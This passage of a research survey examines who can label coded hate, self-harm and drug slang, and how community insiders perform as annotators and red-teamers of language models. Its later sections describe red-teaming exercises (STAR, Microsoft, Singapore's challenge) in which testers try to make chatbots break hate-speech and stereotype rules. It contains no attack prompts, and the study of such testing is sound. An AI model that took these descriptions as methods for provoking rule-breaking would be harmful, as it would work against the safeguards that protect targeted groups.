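The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that fights antisemitism, recruited members of the targeted group as annotators. It launched the Online Hate Index, a classifier trained on labels from Jewish volunteers and its own experts (ADL, 2022).

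For ADL's *How Platforms Rate on Hate*, volunteers attended live training based on an expert guide to antisemitism and completed at least two practice rounds. At least three people labelled each post, and the majority decided. ADL encouraged the volunteers to use their own judgement and experience, then reviewed the results. The volunteers therefore relied on both a shared definition and their own sense of what was antisemitic, two approaches that Röttger and colleagues advise teams not to mix.

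ADL first used the index to measure antisemitism on Twitter and Reddit during one week in August 2021. The classifier searched 4.4 million tweets and 39.9 million Reddit comments for suspicious posts. Three volunteers then read the tweets it selected and a sample of the comments, and at least three ADL experts checked the posts they marked as antisemitic. ADL counted a post only if a majority of each panel agreed. On Twitter, 274 tweets met this standard, or about 62 per million.

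This strict procedure should produce few false alarms by ADL's definition. But the volunteers could only reject posts that the classifier had selected. ADL estimates that the classifier finds about half of antisemitic content and says it detects explicit language better than subtle language. If the classifier missed a new code, a volunteer who knew that code would never see the post. If volunteers recognised a code but the experts did not, ADL dropped the post.

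The project shows that an organisation can recruit and train members of a targeted group to do this work. It doesn't show how much these members improved the classifier, because ADL's report does not compare them with non-Jewish volunteers or record how often they disagreed with the experts.

A week after ADL reported the posts that were still online, more than half of the original posts remained on both platforms. ADL blames poor enforcement, though some of the platforms' reviewers may also have judged the posts differently than ADL did.

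ADL's labels have also been used as an answer key for testing language models. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026) tested two older models on incident reports collected by ADL and the AMCHA Initiative, which monitors antisemitism on US campuses. Adding definitions to the prompt helped most with rhetoric, such as old antisemitic tropes, while adding labelled examples helped most with acts such as assault. An organisation's labels reflect its definitions as well as its knowledge. The researchers wanted cases that two rival definitions of antisemitism both cover, so they left out incidents that AMCHA had labelled only as anti-Israel.

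Human annotators can also label a text with more certainty than it supports. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025), some models did not label certain tweets as antisemitic and responded that more context was needed. The researchers agreed with some of these responses, even though they didn't match the human labels and were scored as wrong.

### What formers could add

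None of these teams reports using formers, people who have left an extremist movement, as annotators. Former gang members helped the Chicago researchers read local references, and formers might do the same for extremist slang. A former could say whether members used "going ER" as a threat, a joke or a test of newcomers. Formers may also know codes from private groups. Riabi and colleagues could search only public groups and channels on Facebook and Telegram, so they could not reach much of the material.

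A team could measure how quickly a former extremist's knowledge of slang goes out of date. The collection by de Kock and colleagues has dated posts from as far back as 2001, so researchers could find words that became common in different years. They could then ask someone who left in 2019 to define words from before and after that year, without showing any examples. The drop in correct answers for later words would show how much the person had missed.

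The team would also need to check whether a former member was guessing or exaggerating. It could add invented words and slang from other movements to the list and see whether the former member confidently defined them. It could also ask two former members who had never met to define the same words separately. A correct definition should also explain how the word is used in posts the former member has not seen.

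Researchers could use the same lists to compare formers directly with scholars. Formers could sort the 3,050 candidates without seeing the scholars' labels. Both groups could then explain their labels for the words they disagreed on, because either group could be wrong and a count of disagreements wouldn't show which.

### Separating coded uses from plain ones

Language models can sort far more posts than scholars or formers can. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 62 crowd workers on 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. The workers correctly said whether one was present 66.8% of the time, compared with 85.0% for GPT-4. They chose the right definition 47.3% of the time, compared with 73.5% for Google's Gemini after it had seen examples. The workers were untrained members of the public, so outperforming them is a weak test,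 and the paper leaves a comparison with specialists to future work.

The researchers then gave GPT-4 an easier task. They supplied a known dog whistle, its coded meaning and a set of sentences that contained it, and asked which sentences used the coded meaning. They asked three times and kept only the answers that were the same each time. On a small test set, about 96% of the sentences that GPT-4 marked as coded were coded. The researchers used this method on about 100,000 passages from Reddit and the US Congress to build Silent Signals, a dataset of 16,550 coded examples.

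When the researchers checked 400 of these examples by hand, 85.3% were correct. Some of the rest were coded, but with a meaning the glossary didn't list. The glossary defines "terrorist" as an Islamophobic dog whistle, for instance, but one Reddit user applied it to liberals who support LGBTQ+ rights. Counting such cases as correct raised the figure to 89.4%.

Most of the remaining errors involved statements by people who referred to a coded meaning without endorsing it. In 2001 the congresswoman Cynthia McKinney warned that many Muslims feared the campaign against terrorism would become a war on Islam. GPT-4 marked her use of "terrorist" as a dog whistle. Unless a person checked them, such labels would flag critics of a code, as would a word list that included Willie Horton's name.

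### Searching for unknown codes

Sorting works only for terms that someone has already listed. Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, tested whether software could find new ones. They gave each program a fifth of the known dog whistles in a collection of posts and had it search for the rest. Older methods, which look for words that appear in similar contexts, scored below 6 out of 100 on a measure that favours accurate suggestions.

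Their own system, EarShot, starts with posts that contain a known dog whistle and looks for other posts with a similar meaning. In the direct version, a small language model reads those posts and lists any dog whistles. In the filtered version, software first discards posts that don't seem hateful or coded, then extracts keywords from the rest. The table gives the best result for each version.

| Posts | Direct: suggestions that were correct | Direct: known terms found | Filtered: suggestions that were correct | Filtered: known terms found |
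|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, where every post had a dog whistle | 20.3% | 56.3% | 14.9% | 13.5% |
| Gab, a far-right network | 3.0% | 13.6% | 14.8% | 1.7% |
| Twitter | 0.9% | 60.3% | 10.0% | 1.5% |

The Twitter figures imply that the direct version made about 8,700 suggestions, far more than most teams could check, and that 82 of them were known terms. The filtered version made about 20 suggestions, of which two were correct. Larger models than those tested would probably do better.

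None of the methods found emoji codes such as the milk emoji. They also missed most newer terms, including "jogger", which racists began to use for Black people in 2020 after white men killed Ahmaud Arbery while he was out running. The filter made subtle codes harder to find because it favoured posts with open slurs.

The scores don't directly measure discovery, because the "unknown" terms were already in a glossary and any real code missing from it would count as a mistake. Sasse and colleagues therefore read through the suggestions themselves. Some finds are convincing, such as "zogbots", which builds on an antisemitic abbreviation for "Zionist Occupied Government". Others are doubtful, such as "oligarchy", which they list as an antisemitic code because one user wrote it next to "deep state". That user may just have meant rule by the rich. Someone who knows the community would have to look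 at many more uses before adding the word to a list.

A gap in one dataset can also pass to later ones built from it. Mendelsohn and colleagues built their glossary from public sources, Kruk and colleagues used it to collect Silent Signals, and Sasse and colleagues used Silent Signals as their Reddit test. A code missing from the glossary could therefore be missing from Silent Signals and the Reddit test too.

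Sasse and colleagues recommend that people review the software's output before anyone acts on it. They warn that the software could flag minority groups' ordinary language as coded hate, or expose codes that activists use to protect themselves. A reviewer who knows only that a phrase is coded can't tell these cases apart from extremist slang.

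## Who can label slang about self-harm and drugs?

When people who self-harm or use drugs write to each other in slang, the person most at risk is often the writer. Unlike hate speech, this slang has no targeted group, and the insiders are members of the community that uses it. The same slang appears in cries for help, advice between friends, jokes, and encouragement to do something dangerous. A wrong label can leave someone in danger or shut down a conversation that was keeping them safe.

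### How the purpose of a label changes the answer

Teams label these posts for different reasons. Platform moderators want to know whether a post breaks the rules. Outreach workers want to know whether someone needs help now. Health surveillance researchers, who track a problem across a whole population, want to know whether the post reports a real case. Harm-reduction workers, who try to make drug use or self-harm less dangerous for people who aren't ready to stop, want to know whether the post could keep someone safer. The posts in this table are invented.

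| Post | Does it break the rules? | Does the writer need help now? | Does it report a current case? | Could it keep someone safer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pupil jokes that homework makes them want to die | No | Probably not | No | No |
| Someone who has just hurt themselves asks how to prevent infection | Depends on the platform | Yes | Yes | Yes, if somebody answers well |
| Someone celebrates a year without self-harm, with healed scars visible | Depends on the platform | Probably not | No | Yes |
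| Someone warns that pills going around are unusually strong | Possibly | Unclear | Probably | Yes |

If a team collects labels for outreach and reuses them to train removal software, the software will delete posts by the people the team wanted to help.

Removing self-harm content can also harm the people who posted it. For *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* (2026), Marchant, Lewis and colleagues surveyed 5,294 social media users, most of whom had a history of self-harm. Half said that the restrictions platforms introduced in 2019 made social media feel safer. But among the 1,027 people who answered a question about losing a post because it showed scars, 58% called the removal extremely harmful at the time and another 31% called it harmful. The researchers recruited volunteers through a self-harm research register and social media,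 so these proportions may not hold more widely. The question also concerned only the people who posted the pictures, and someone else trying not to relapse might have wanted them hidden.

The most explicit posts may not be the most useful for outreach. The Medical Research Foundation's *Self-harm study finds social media can be a space for emotional expression* (2026) describes research at King's College London on 20 people aged 13 to 25. None of the images they posted in a 14-day window around an episode of self-harm showed self-harm explicitly. When participants mentioned it in text, they were mostly encouraging others to seek help. They posted fewer images on the day they hurt themselves, and some played down their distress. In this small group, a search for "self-harm" would mostly have found posts meant to help someone else.

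### Slang in two self-harm communities

In *Inside the world of non-suicidal self-injury e-communities*, Sukhija, Mancinelli and colleagues (2025) studied slang in two Reddit communities, one strictly moderated and one loosely moderated. The researchers, who work in psychology and medicine, could not decode some of the words until they found a post in which a member had defined the most popular ones, which gave them a list of 16 terms. The five most common named self-injury itself, the severity of a wound, blood, and a type of dressing.

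They then collected 410 threads that used at least one of the five, and sorted each by its main purpose.

| Main purpose of the thread | Threads |
|---|---|
| Support, venting and belonging | 103 |
| Medical care and reducing harm | 102 |
| Sarcasm and self-deprecation | 67 |
| Curiosity about self-harm | 54 |
| Addiction and relapse | 26 |
| Self-worth and validation | 25 |
| Hiding or managing scars | 25 |
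| Negative consequences | 8 |

A word list would treat all 410 threads alike. In most of the 102 medical threads, the writer asked how to close or clean a wound. Removing these threads might leave the writers with no advice, though Sukhija and colleagues point out that the advice could also be wrong. The 25 threads on validation are more worrying, because some of the writers felt that only severe injuries made their distress count. Some members did not know the slang themselves and asked what the words meant (four threads), while others objected to giving cute nicknames to something so serious (two threads).

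The two communities used the same words for different purposes. The strictly moderated one had 80 medical threads and 8 sarcastic ones, while the loosely moderated one had 22 and 59. The paper reports no significant difference between the communities across the eight purposes, but with about 200 threads from each, these gaps are far too large to be chance. An annotator who learned the slang in one community could easily misjudge posts in the other.

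Software that scores the emotional tone of words rated the strictly moderated community as more negative than the other one. It may have scored the other community's jokes literally, since Sukhija and colleagues found that the sarcastic posts often contained serious information.

The insider's contribution to this study was the glossary. The three coders reached at least 90% agreement by discussing and refining the categories together, so the figure doesn't show how well they would agree when working alone. They also didn't ask members to check their understanding of the posts.

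### SHINES and its emoji matrix

In *Just a Scratch*, Ghosh, Singh and colleagues (2025) built SHINES, a dataset of 5,206 posts labelled as self-harm or not, and CESM-100, a guide to 100 emojis. The three annotators were a postdoctoral researcher, an assistant professor and a computational linguist, and the paper doesn't mention any experience of self-harm among them. A psychiatrist checked the labelling scheme and the emoji meanings.

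The annotators agreed well on which posts were about self-harm, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78. An emoji guide gives each emoji's usual meaning and its meaning in posts about self-harm. It also rates how often each emoji accompanies casual remarks and how often it accompanies serious intent, as low, medium or high. The laughing face with tears, for example, is rated high for casual remarks and medium for serious intent, because people also use it to hide pain.

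Ghosh and colleagues trained three small language models with and without the guide. In one version the models learned only to classify posts, and in another they also learned to pick out the casual and serious passages. The table gives F1 scores for detecting self-harm.

| Model | Posts only, no guide | Posts only, with guide | Posts and passages, no guide | Posts and passages, with guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
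| Llama 3 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Mental-Alpaca | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| MentalLlama | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The guide added between one and four points, some of which may come from how the team built it. The annotators studied emojis in the posts they had collected, and the researchers later used a fifth of the data for testing, so the guide probably reflects some of the test posts. ChatGPT also wrote 1,000 of the training posts. Its emojis looked unnatural, so two annotators changed them by hand, which means the models learned from those posts how outsiders think people who self-harm use emojis.

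The labels are poorly suited to jokes that hide real distress. Every post labelled as not self-harm contains a passage marked as casual, and none contains one marked as serious. Of the 2,499 posts labelled as self-harm, 2,488 contain a serious passage and only 34 contain a casual one. The sarcastic threads that Sukhija and colleagues describe would be hard to label under this scheme.

One example that the paper counts as a success shows why the annotators' background could matter. A post describes an inner garden full of weeds, where thorns keep pricking the writer and drawing blood. Llama 3 first classified it as self-harm, but with training and the guide it switched to "not self-harm", the label the paper treats as correct. Someone who has self-harmed might doubt that label. A team could ask people with lived experience to write their own version of the guide and relabel the test posts,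 then see whether the two guides still ranked the same way.

### Young people's labels on their own messages

People with lived experience can also label what they wrote or received. *I'm gonna KMS* (Ali, Qadir and colleagues, 2024; "KMS" means "kill myself") used data from the same Instagram project as Park and colleagues. The project's 195 participants donated 32,055 private conversations and marked 12 as involving self-injury, while research assistants marked 394. Among the images, videos and audio that Park and colleagues examined, participants marked 2 and research assistants marked 18.

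Ali and colleagues checked whether the assistants had mistaken hundreds of jokes for danger by reading 5,001 conversations, including the flagged ones and others found by keyword. In 1,224 of them, people used language about suicide or self-harm, across 2,019 separate exchanges. About 70% of these exchanges were exaggeration, jokes or general talk about the subject, 23% concerned the speakers' own experiences, and 7% concerned someone else's.

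In 203 exchanges, participants disclosed an imminent risk, such as recent self-harm or a plan to die. No conversation contained more than 15 exchanges, so the 12 conversations that participants flagged could have included at most 180 of these disclosures. An outreach worker who relied on the young people's labels would have missed many of the cases they most need to find.

The instructions probably explain much of this. Participants flagged what felt uncomfortable or unsafe, and the project defined the self-injury category as messages that promote it. A friend who confides that they have relapsed isn't promoting self-injury, and the person they tell may feel trusted rather than unsafe. The assistants may have applied the category more broadly. Park and colleagues suggest a "third-person effect", in which people assume that others are more easily harmed by what they see than they are.

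Neither set of labels records who was in danger. Ali and colleagues, who counted the 203 disclosures, were also outsiders and didn't ask the writers whether they meant what they wrote. To find out, a project would have to ask each person separately whether a message upset them, whether the writer was serious, and whether anyone needed help.

The study also shows that published slang lists can fit private talk poorly. The researchers searched for terms from earlier studies and online slang dictionaries. Those with no hits included "unalive" and the eating-disorder term "thinspo". People have less need to disguise their words in private messages than in public posts. However, the list of terms without hits also includes everyday words such as "needle", so it may include terms that did appear but had no relevant uses.

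### Telling a joke from a disclosure

Two years later, in *Triaging Casual From Critical*, Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues (2026) used the same exchanges to train software to distinguish personal disclosures, talk about someone else, and hyperbole, their name for jokes and exaggeration. The paper's table lists 498 disclosures and 1,262 cases of hyperbole, but its text swaps the two numbers. The table's version fits what Ali and colleagues found.

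DistilBERT, a small language model, classified single messages with 89% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 91% when it could read the whole exchange. The changes within each category were larger than this average change.

| Category | Share found from single messages | Share found from whole exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbole | 97% | 94% |
| Talk about someone else | 78% | 95% |
| Personal disclosure | 73% | 79% |

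Even with the whole exchange, the model missed about a fifth of the personal disclosures. Of the 83 single-message errors categorized in the paper, the most common kind was mistaking a disclosure for hyperbole, with 39 cases. This is the worst mistake for outreach, and an overall accuracy of 91% does not show it.

The replies often made the meaning clear. The model first interpreted one message about wanting to die as hyperbole, then corrected this when the friend's alarmed reply was included. In another exchange, repeated laughter showed that an apparent injury was a joke. Friends know how the writer usually talks, so their replies give an annotator some of an insider's knowledge without the need to recruit one. Some words still need explaining, such as "suicides," a sprinting drill that one group complained about doing on the track.

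These scores may be too high. The researchers roughly doubled their data by adding reworded copies of the exchanges. If they did this before setting the test data aside, versions of the same exchange could have appeared in both training and testing. The labels used for scoring also came from researchers, not from the young people who wrote the messages.

### How often clinicians agree

Clinicians often label this material because they know the warning signs and have treated people at risk. They can agree closely on how much danger a post suggests. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists independently rated the same 20 posts for suicide risk, using a written guide with four levels. Each pair disagreed on only two or three posts, and never by more than one level. This is encouraging, but 20 posts are too few to be conclusive, and a single psychiatrist labelled the other 496 posts in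 the dataset.

Grading a chatbot's reply is harder, because clinicians must decide what someone in distress ought to hear. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a review in which psychiatrists and psychologists assessed more than 1,800 replies. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. That range covers replies about suicide, other mental health emergencies and emotional reliance on AI, with no separate figure for suicide.

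How good this agreement is depends on how often the clinicians would have agreed by chance. If they approved half of the replies, chance agreement would be 50%, and the range of agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If they approved 80%, chance agreement would be 68%, and kappa would be only 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI chose difficult conversations, so the first case may be closer to the truth.

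The same review found that an updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm than GPT-4o, an older model. Different graders would probably still find a difference that large, but they might not find a gap of only a few points between two models.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found much weaker agreement. Three psychiatrists used a shared scoring guide with eight factors covering safety and quality to grade 360 replies from four chatbots to invented messages about mental health. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when raters give each reply similar scores and near 0 when scores for the same reply vary as much as scores for different replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the common minimum of 0.40.

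The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm and least about replies on ADHD. On one factor, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.20, meaning they agreed less than would be expected by chance. Some psychiatrists were consistently stricter than others, by an average of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

Interviews suggested that the three psychiatrists had different ideas of good care. One put safety first, another wanted above all to keep the person talking, and the third gave more weight to culture. A reply that immediately directs someone to a crisis line might please the first and worry the second. Averaging their scores would produce a standard that none of them holds. The study is too small to show how common each approach is, but it does show that shared training and a detailed guide don't guarantee agreement.

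Clinicians may agree more on some qualities of a reply than on others. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support replies, not specifically about suicide. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on how much a reply soothed the user, 0.69 on how much it reframed the problem, and 0.40 on how much it endorsed the user.

Some developers now use a language model as the grader. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared a model's ratings of simulated conversations with clinicians' ratings. In 4.5% of 1,350 pairs of ratings, the model passed a reply a clinician considered potentially very harmful, and in 3.9% it did the reverse. These rates look low partly because most replies weren't dangerous. The model gave its most serious rating to 21.8% of 450 items. If each item was paired with three clinicians' ratings, as the totals suggest, the model missed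 at least a fifth of the replies clinicians put in the most serious category.

### What clinicians and people with lived experience notice

Agreement among clinicians doesn't show that they can predict who will come to harm. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgement predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance. But clinicians do have experience with many patients, which one person's history can't provide. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of how chatbots talk with adolescents about mental health, drew on twelve clinicians with 2 to 26 years of practice, who together had worked in schools, hospitals, community services and private clinics.

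People with lived experience know more about why someone stays silent. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed 202 people with recent mental health problems. Their most common reason for turning to chatbots, even when care was available, was that they thought telling another person would have bad consequences for them. They also preferred honesty to warmth in a reply. A clinician might approve of a reply that urges the user to tell their family, but the user may have turned to the chatbot to avoid doing that.

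There is a similar contrast in the Reddit threads, where eleven people asked how to treat a wound without proper supplies or without going to hospital. An outreach worker needs to know whether home care is safe, which a clinician can judge. The worker also needs to know what the writer fears about the hospital and which answer would make the writer more likely to go, and someone who has been in that position can explain this.

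None of these studies had clinicians and people with lived experience grade the same replies, so it isn't clear how often their judgements would conflict. A team could ask both groups whether each reply is medically safe and whether the person reading it would keep talking. Clinicians are better qualified to judge safety, while people with lived experience may be better at judging whether the person would keep talking. However, someone who has recovered may remember a crisis differently from how it felt at the time.

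### How drug slang lists are built and how they age

Researchers who monitor drug use usually start with a list of terms. Some lists come from officials, such as the code words published by the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Others come from forums, where software looks for words used in the same contexts as known drug names. More recently, researchers have asked language models to suggest synonyms. The official lists depend on what the authorities have learned, the forum lists on what people write in public, and the models' suggestions on older text of both kinds.

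In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) compared six slang lists, including the DEA's, with GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They first tested words that also have a common innocent meaning, such as "fenty" (fentanyl or a make-up brand) and "smack" (heroin or a blow). In a third test, the models had to find posts about opioids among tweets not selected by keyword.

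| Test | Best list's F1 | Language models' F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets with "fenty" | 0.126 | 0.824–0.972 |
| Tweets with "smack" | 0.009 | 0.540–0.862 |
| Tweets not selected by keyword | 0.540 | 0.544–0.769 |

Only 6.7% of the 492 "fenty" tweets were about opioids, and the best list scored the same as a program would by accepting all of them. The result for "smack" implies that about 27 of 5,895 tweets were about heroin. On tweets nobody had preselected, however, the best list nearly matched the weakest model. A list can work well when its terms are unambiguous.

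To imitate new slang, the researchers took 160 tweets, half of them about opioids, and replaced the ambiguous words with the names of Pokémon characters. When the models labeled a tweet as being about opioids, they were right 98% of the time, but on average they found only 59% of the opioid tweets. They could infer the meaning of an unknown word if the rest of the tweet was clearly about drugs, but a short message with little more than the code lacks that context. Newer models have replaced all four models, but the same limit applies to any reader who has only the text.

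An outdated slang list can distort health surveillance. A list that misses the same share of posts every year can still show whether drug use is rising, but if people gradually move to new words, the count will fall even when use has not. Old words can also come to refer to different drugs. "Blues" can mean oxycodone tablets, but many pills sold as oxycodone in the United States are now counterfeits that contain fentanyl. A list that still translates the word as oxycodone would put some posts about "blues" under the wrong drug.

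Content restrictions can also stop a model from labeling posts. GPT-4's restrictions blocked 987 tweets with the word "lean", which can mean a drink containing codeine. Carpenter and colleagues counted blocked tweets as unrelated to opioids because most of those they checked were unrelated, but a team studying more explicit posts could lose the ones it most wanted to study.

### Who checks the drug labels

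In the study by Carpenter and colleagues, a researcher on the team who specialises in biomedical data science labelled the tweets, and a bioengineer on the team relabelled 2,000 of them. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.56, or 0.69 if "unsure" counted as "not opioid-related". The team had no firm rule for how closely a tweet had to concern opioids. It used the first researcher's labels as the answer key. She read every tweet for the words "fenty" and "smack", but for the larger collections she read only a small sample of the tweets that GPT-4 had rejected, so the scores for those collections are less certain.

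Three doctoral students in computer science labelled posts for drug use and overdose symptoms in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multi-Class and Multi-Label Detection of Drug Use* (2025). They labelled 2,000 posts by hand, then corrected a language model's labels for the rest. Correcting a model's labels saves time, but annotators who don't know the slang could miss plausible errors like those in the mistranslated incel post.

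Neither project reports asking people who use drugs, or harm-reduction workers, to check its terms or labels, so neither measures how they would compare with outsiders. There are good reasons to expect these insiders to help. A person who uses drugs may know what a word means locally this month, and a harm-reduction worker hears how many different people use it. Either might recognise a warning about a dangerous batch that an outsider would mistake for an advertisement. But each knows some places and drugs better than others, and neither can tell from a name what a pill contains.

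Researchers could check labels for drug slang against chemical evidence, which isn't available for most coded language. Drug-checking services analyse samples that people bring in, and many record what the seller called each one. Researchers could ask people who use drugs, harm-reduction workers, addiction doctors and data scientists in the same city what each term currently means, then compare their answers with those records. Repeating the test every few months would also let them measure how quickly each group's knowledge goes out of date.

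## What do insiders add when they test a language model?

People who know a community's slang can test a chatbot as well as label posts. Testing involves attacking the model and judging its replies. Insiders might be better at attacking because they know phrases that outsiders don't, or at judging because they notice harm in replies that look innocent.

*STAR*, a Google DeepMind study (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), measured both. Its insiders belonged to groups that hateful language can target. The researchers did not recruit anyone for knowing the coded language a community uses, and they did not test coded terms.

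### How STAR works

In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary language model. Before each conversation, a program generated the tester's instructions from a template. The instructions specified which rule to try to make the model break, how hard to push, and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking up information. Testers chose the topic themselves. For the rules on hate speech and discriminatory stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target, defined by race, gender or both.

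The program combined these settings at random so that testers would cover the intended range evenly. People who choose for themselves tend to return to familiar subjects and faults that are easy to find. Weidinger and colleagues sorted conversations from STAR and two earlier exercises into themes, using just under 4,000 from each. A theme centred on gender bias contained 1,013 of STAR's conversations, compared with 140 from an exercise by Anthropic and 45 from a public contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Anthropic's testers, who had more open instructions, most often asked for help with malicious acts.

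Two annotators, chosen to match the conversation's subject, then judge each conversation. If the template named Asian people, both annotators are Asian. Medical professionals judge conversations that test medical rules, and fact-checkers judge those about public debate. Matching limits what a team can test, because the team needs enough annotators from every group. The researchers could not recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as they had planned.

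Two annotators each choose one of four answers, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and write down their reasons. If their answers are at least two steps apart, an arbitrator from the same group reads the conversation and both sets of reasons, then gives a rating and an explanation. The team keeps all three ratings.

In one dispute, a user had described racism by white women, and the annotators disagreed about whether the model's reply stereotyped white women. The arbitrator accepted part of each argument but decided that the model had only acknowledged the user's experience. Other disputes were about the rule, such as whether a story that contains a stereotype "promotes" it. Written reasons help a team see which disagreements come from an unclear rule, which the team can fix, and which come from differences in people's experience, which it can't remove.

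Arbitration has two weaknesses. The arbitrator reads the other annotators' arguments before deciding, so a well-written argument may persuade them even if it is wrong. The study did not compare arbitrators with a third annotator who judged alone. The procedure also misses some opposite verdicts, because "probably broke the rule" and "probably didn't" are only one step apart, which is too close to trigger arbitration.

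### What the matched annotators flagged

To compare members with outsiders, the researchers sent some of the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes to annotators from other groups. Members alone rated 59% of the conversations on these topics, outsiders alone rated 24%, and both rated 17%. According to the paper's text, members judged that the model broke the rule in 45% of cases and outsiders in 30%, but the table it cites shows a much smaller gap.

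| Rule | Flagged by members | Flagged by outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Both rules together | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if members and outsiders really flagged at the same rate. The paper gives a p-value of 0.01 for both the 15-point gap and the 6-point gap. The 30% is probably a mistake, because a 15-point gap would have a far smaller p-value with the same number of conversations. If the gap is 6 points with a p-value of 0.01, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 11 points.

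The table itself seems inconsistent, because the outsiders' combined rate of 39% is lower than both of the rates it should combine. The safest reading is that members flagged somewhat more hate speech than outsiders did, and that the study found no clear difference for stereotypes.

The p-values probably understate the uncertainty. A simple comparison of percentages treats the ratings as independent, but the study's 286 annotators gave an average of at least 58 ratings each, so one unusually strict person could affect dozens of results.

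The instructions may also have led members to flag more, because they described people with lived experience as the best judges of harm to their own group. Some "members" did not belong to a minority, since the groups included white people and men. The paper doesn't break the gap down by group, so the overall gap could hide opposite gaps like those Suvarna and colleagues found when people labelled posts.

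The researchers read a sample of the annotators' written reasons. In that sample, members objected more often than outsiders when a conversation referred to their group indirectly or when a stereotype was flattering. Outsiders objected more often when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudice, and they were more willing to accept a disclaimer as enough. The indirect references are the closest STAR comes to coded language, but the researchers did not count them.

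### Why flagging more isn't the same as finding more

Suppose a model breaks the rule in 40 of 100 conversations. Outsiders flag 39 and members flag 45, roughly as in STAR. The other numbers in this table are invented.

| Annotators | Conversations flagged | Real violations found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 39 | 33 | 6 |
| Members who notice more | 45 | 39 | 6 |
| Members who are only stricter | 45 | 33 | 12 |

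Members flag at the same rate in the last two rows, but they find something new only in the second-to-last row. STAR had no independent record of which conversations broke the rule, so its results fit either row.

Weidinger and colleagues argue that members of a group are the more legitimate judges of offence against it. If a team accepts this, extra flags from members count as real violations by definition. Whether a model understood a coded term is a question of fact, so the argument doesn't cover it. A team could test members' flags on that question by mixing conversations that contain a known code with similar ones that use the same words innocently. Annotators who know the code should flag more of the coded conversations than other annotators do, without flagging more of the innocent ones.

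The same problem affects counts of successful attacks, because ten attacks can all expose the same fault. To measure what insiders add as red-teamers, a team would need to count the separate faults that insiders found and outsiders missed.

STAR compared only success rates. Half of the attacks on each group came from its members and half from outsiders. Members made the model break the assigned rule in 26% of their attacks and outsiders in 29%. Members made it break any rule in 41% of their attacks and outsiders in 35%. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the results are too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage for either side.

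The researchers had expected members' attacks to be more realistic because members would know the stereotypes that real abusers use, but a success rate doesn't measure realism. The detailed instructions may also have left members little room to use what they knew. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that such instructions can constrain specialists, and suggest that specialists use them as a starting point. The result also doesn't show how someone from a speaking community would do.

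### What companies report

Microsoft's red team had examined more than 100 products by October 2024. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), the team says it calls in specialists when it can't judge a model's answer itself, for example in medicine or cybersecurity. It considers language models good enough to judge simpler questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech.

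That may be true of open hate speech, but coded hate speech can be as specialised as medicine. If a model judging a post doesn't know the code, nothing prompts it to flag the post for help. Llama 3.3, for example, produced a fluent but wrong translation of an incel's post about suicide and mass murder.

Microsoft's testers also played users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who intended to self-harm. The company was working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for such tests, including examples of acceptable and risky replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how often the chatbots failed, compare these experts with people who have self-harmed, or describe any test of self-harm slang.

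The clearest repair in the report is a security fix unrelated to language. Testers found a flaw in an outdated video component, and Microsoft updated the component and isolated it from the network. Microsoft also put its Phi-3 models through repeated rounds of testing and repair, which covered many kinds of harm. The report doesn't connect any particular improvement to a tester's knowledge of a community.

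OpenAI's review by psychiatrists and psychologists reports that replies about suicide and self-harm improved in a way users would notice. But it did not test whether people with lived experience would have found different faults.

### What public exercises found

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence tested four models for cultural stereotypes. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 specialists from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, tested the models in person in November 2024. Another 308 people took part online the following month. The specialists knew the stereotypes of their own countries but didn't necessarily belong to the stereotyped groups.

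The participants began by listing the stereotypes that mattered most in their own countries. Indian participants added caste, which was missing from the American list of categories IMDA had used to start the discussion. Chinese participants contributed "hit the porcelain", an expression that originally described elderly people who fake injuries to get money. An outsider who translated it word for word would not see the insult.

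The specialists then behaved like ordinary users and flagged replies they considered biased. Trained annotators checked the flags. In English, the annotators upheld 408 of 829 flags, or 49%. In regional languages, they upheld 927 of 1,380, or 67%. The difference was largest for stereotypes unique to one country, where the annotators upheld 44% of flags in English and 77% in regional languages.

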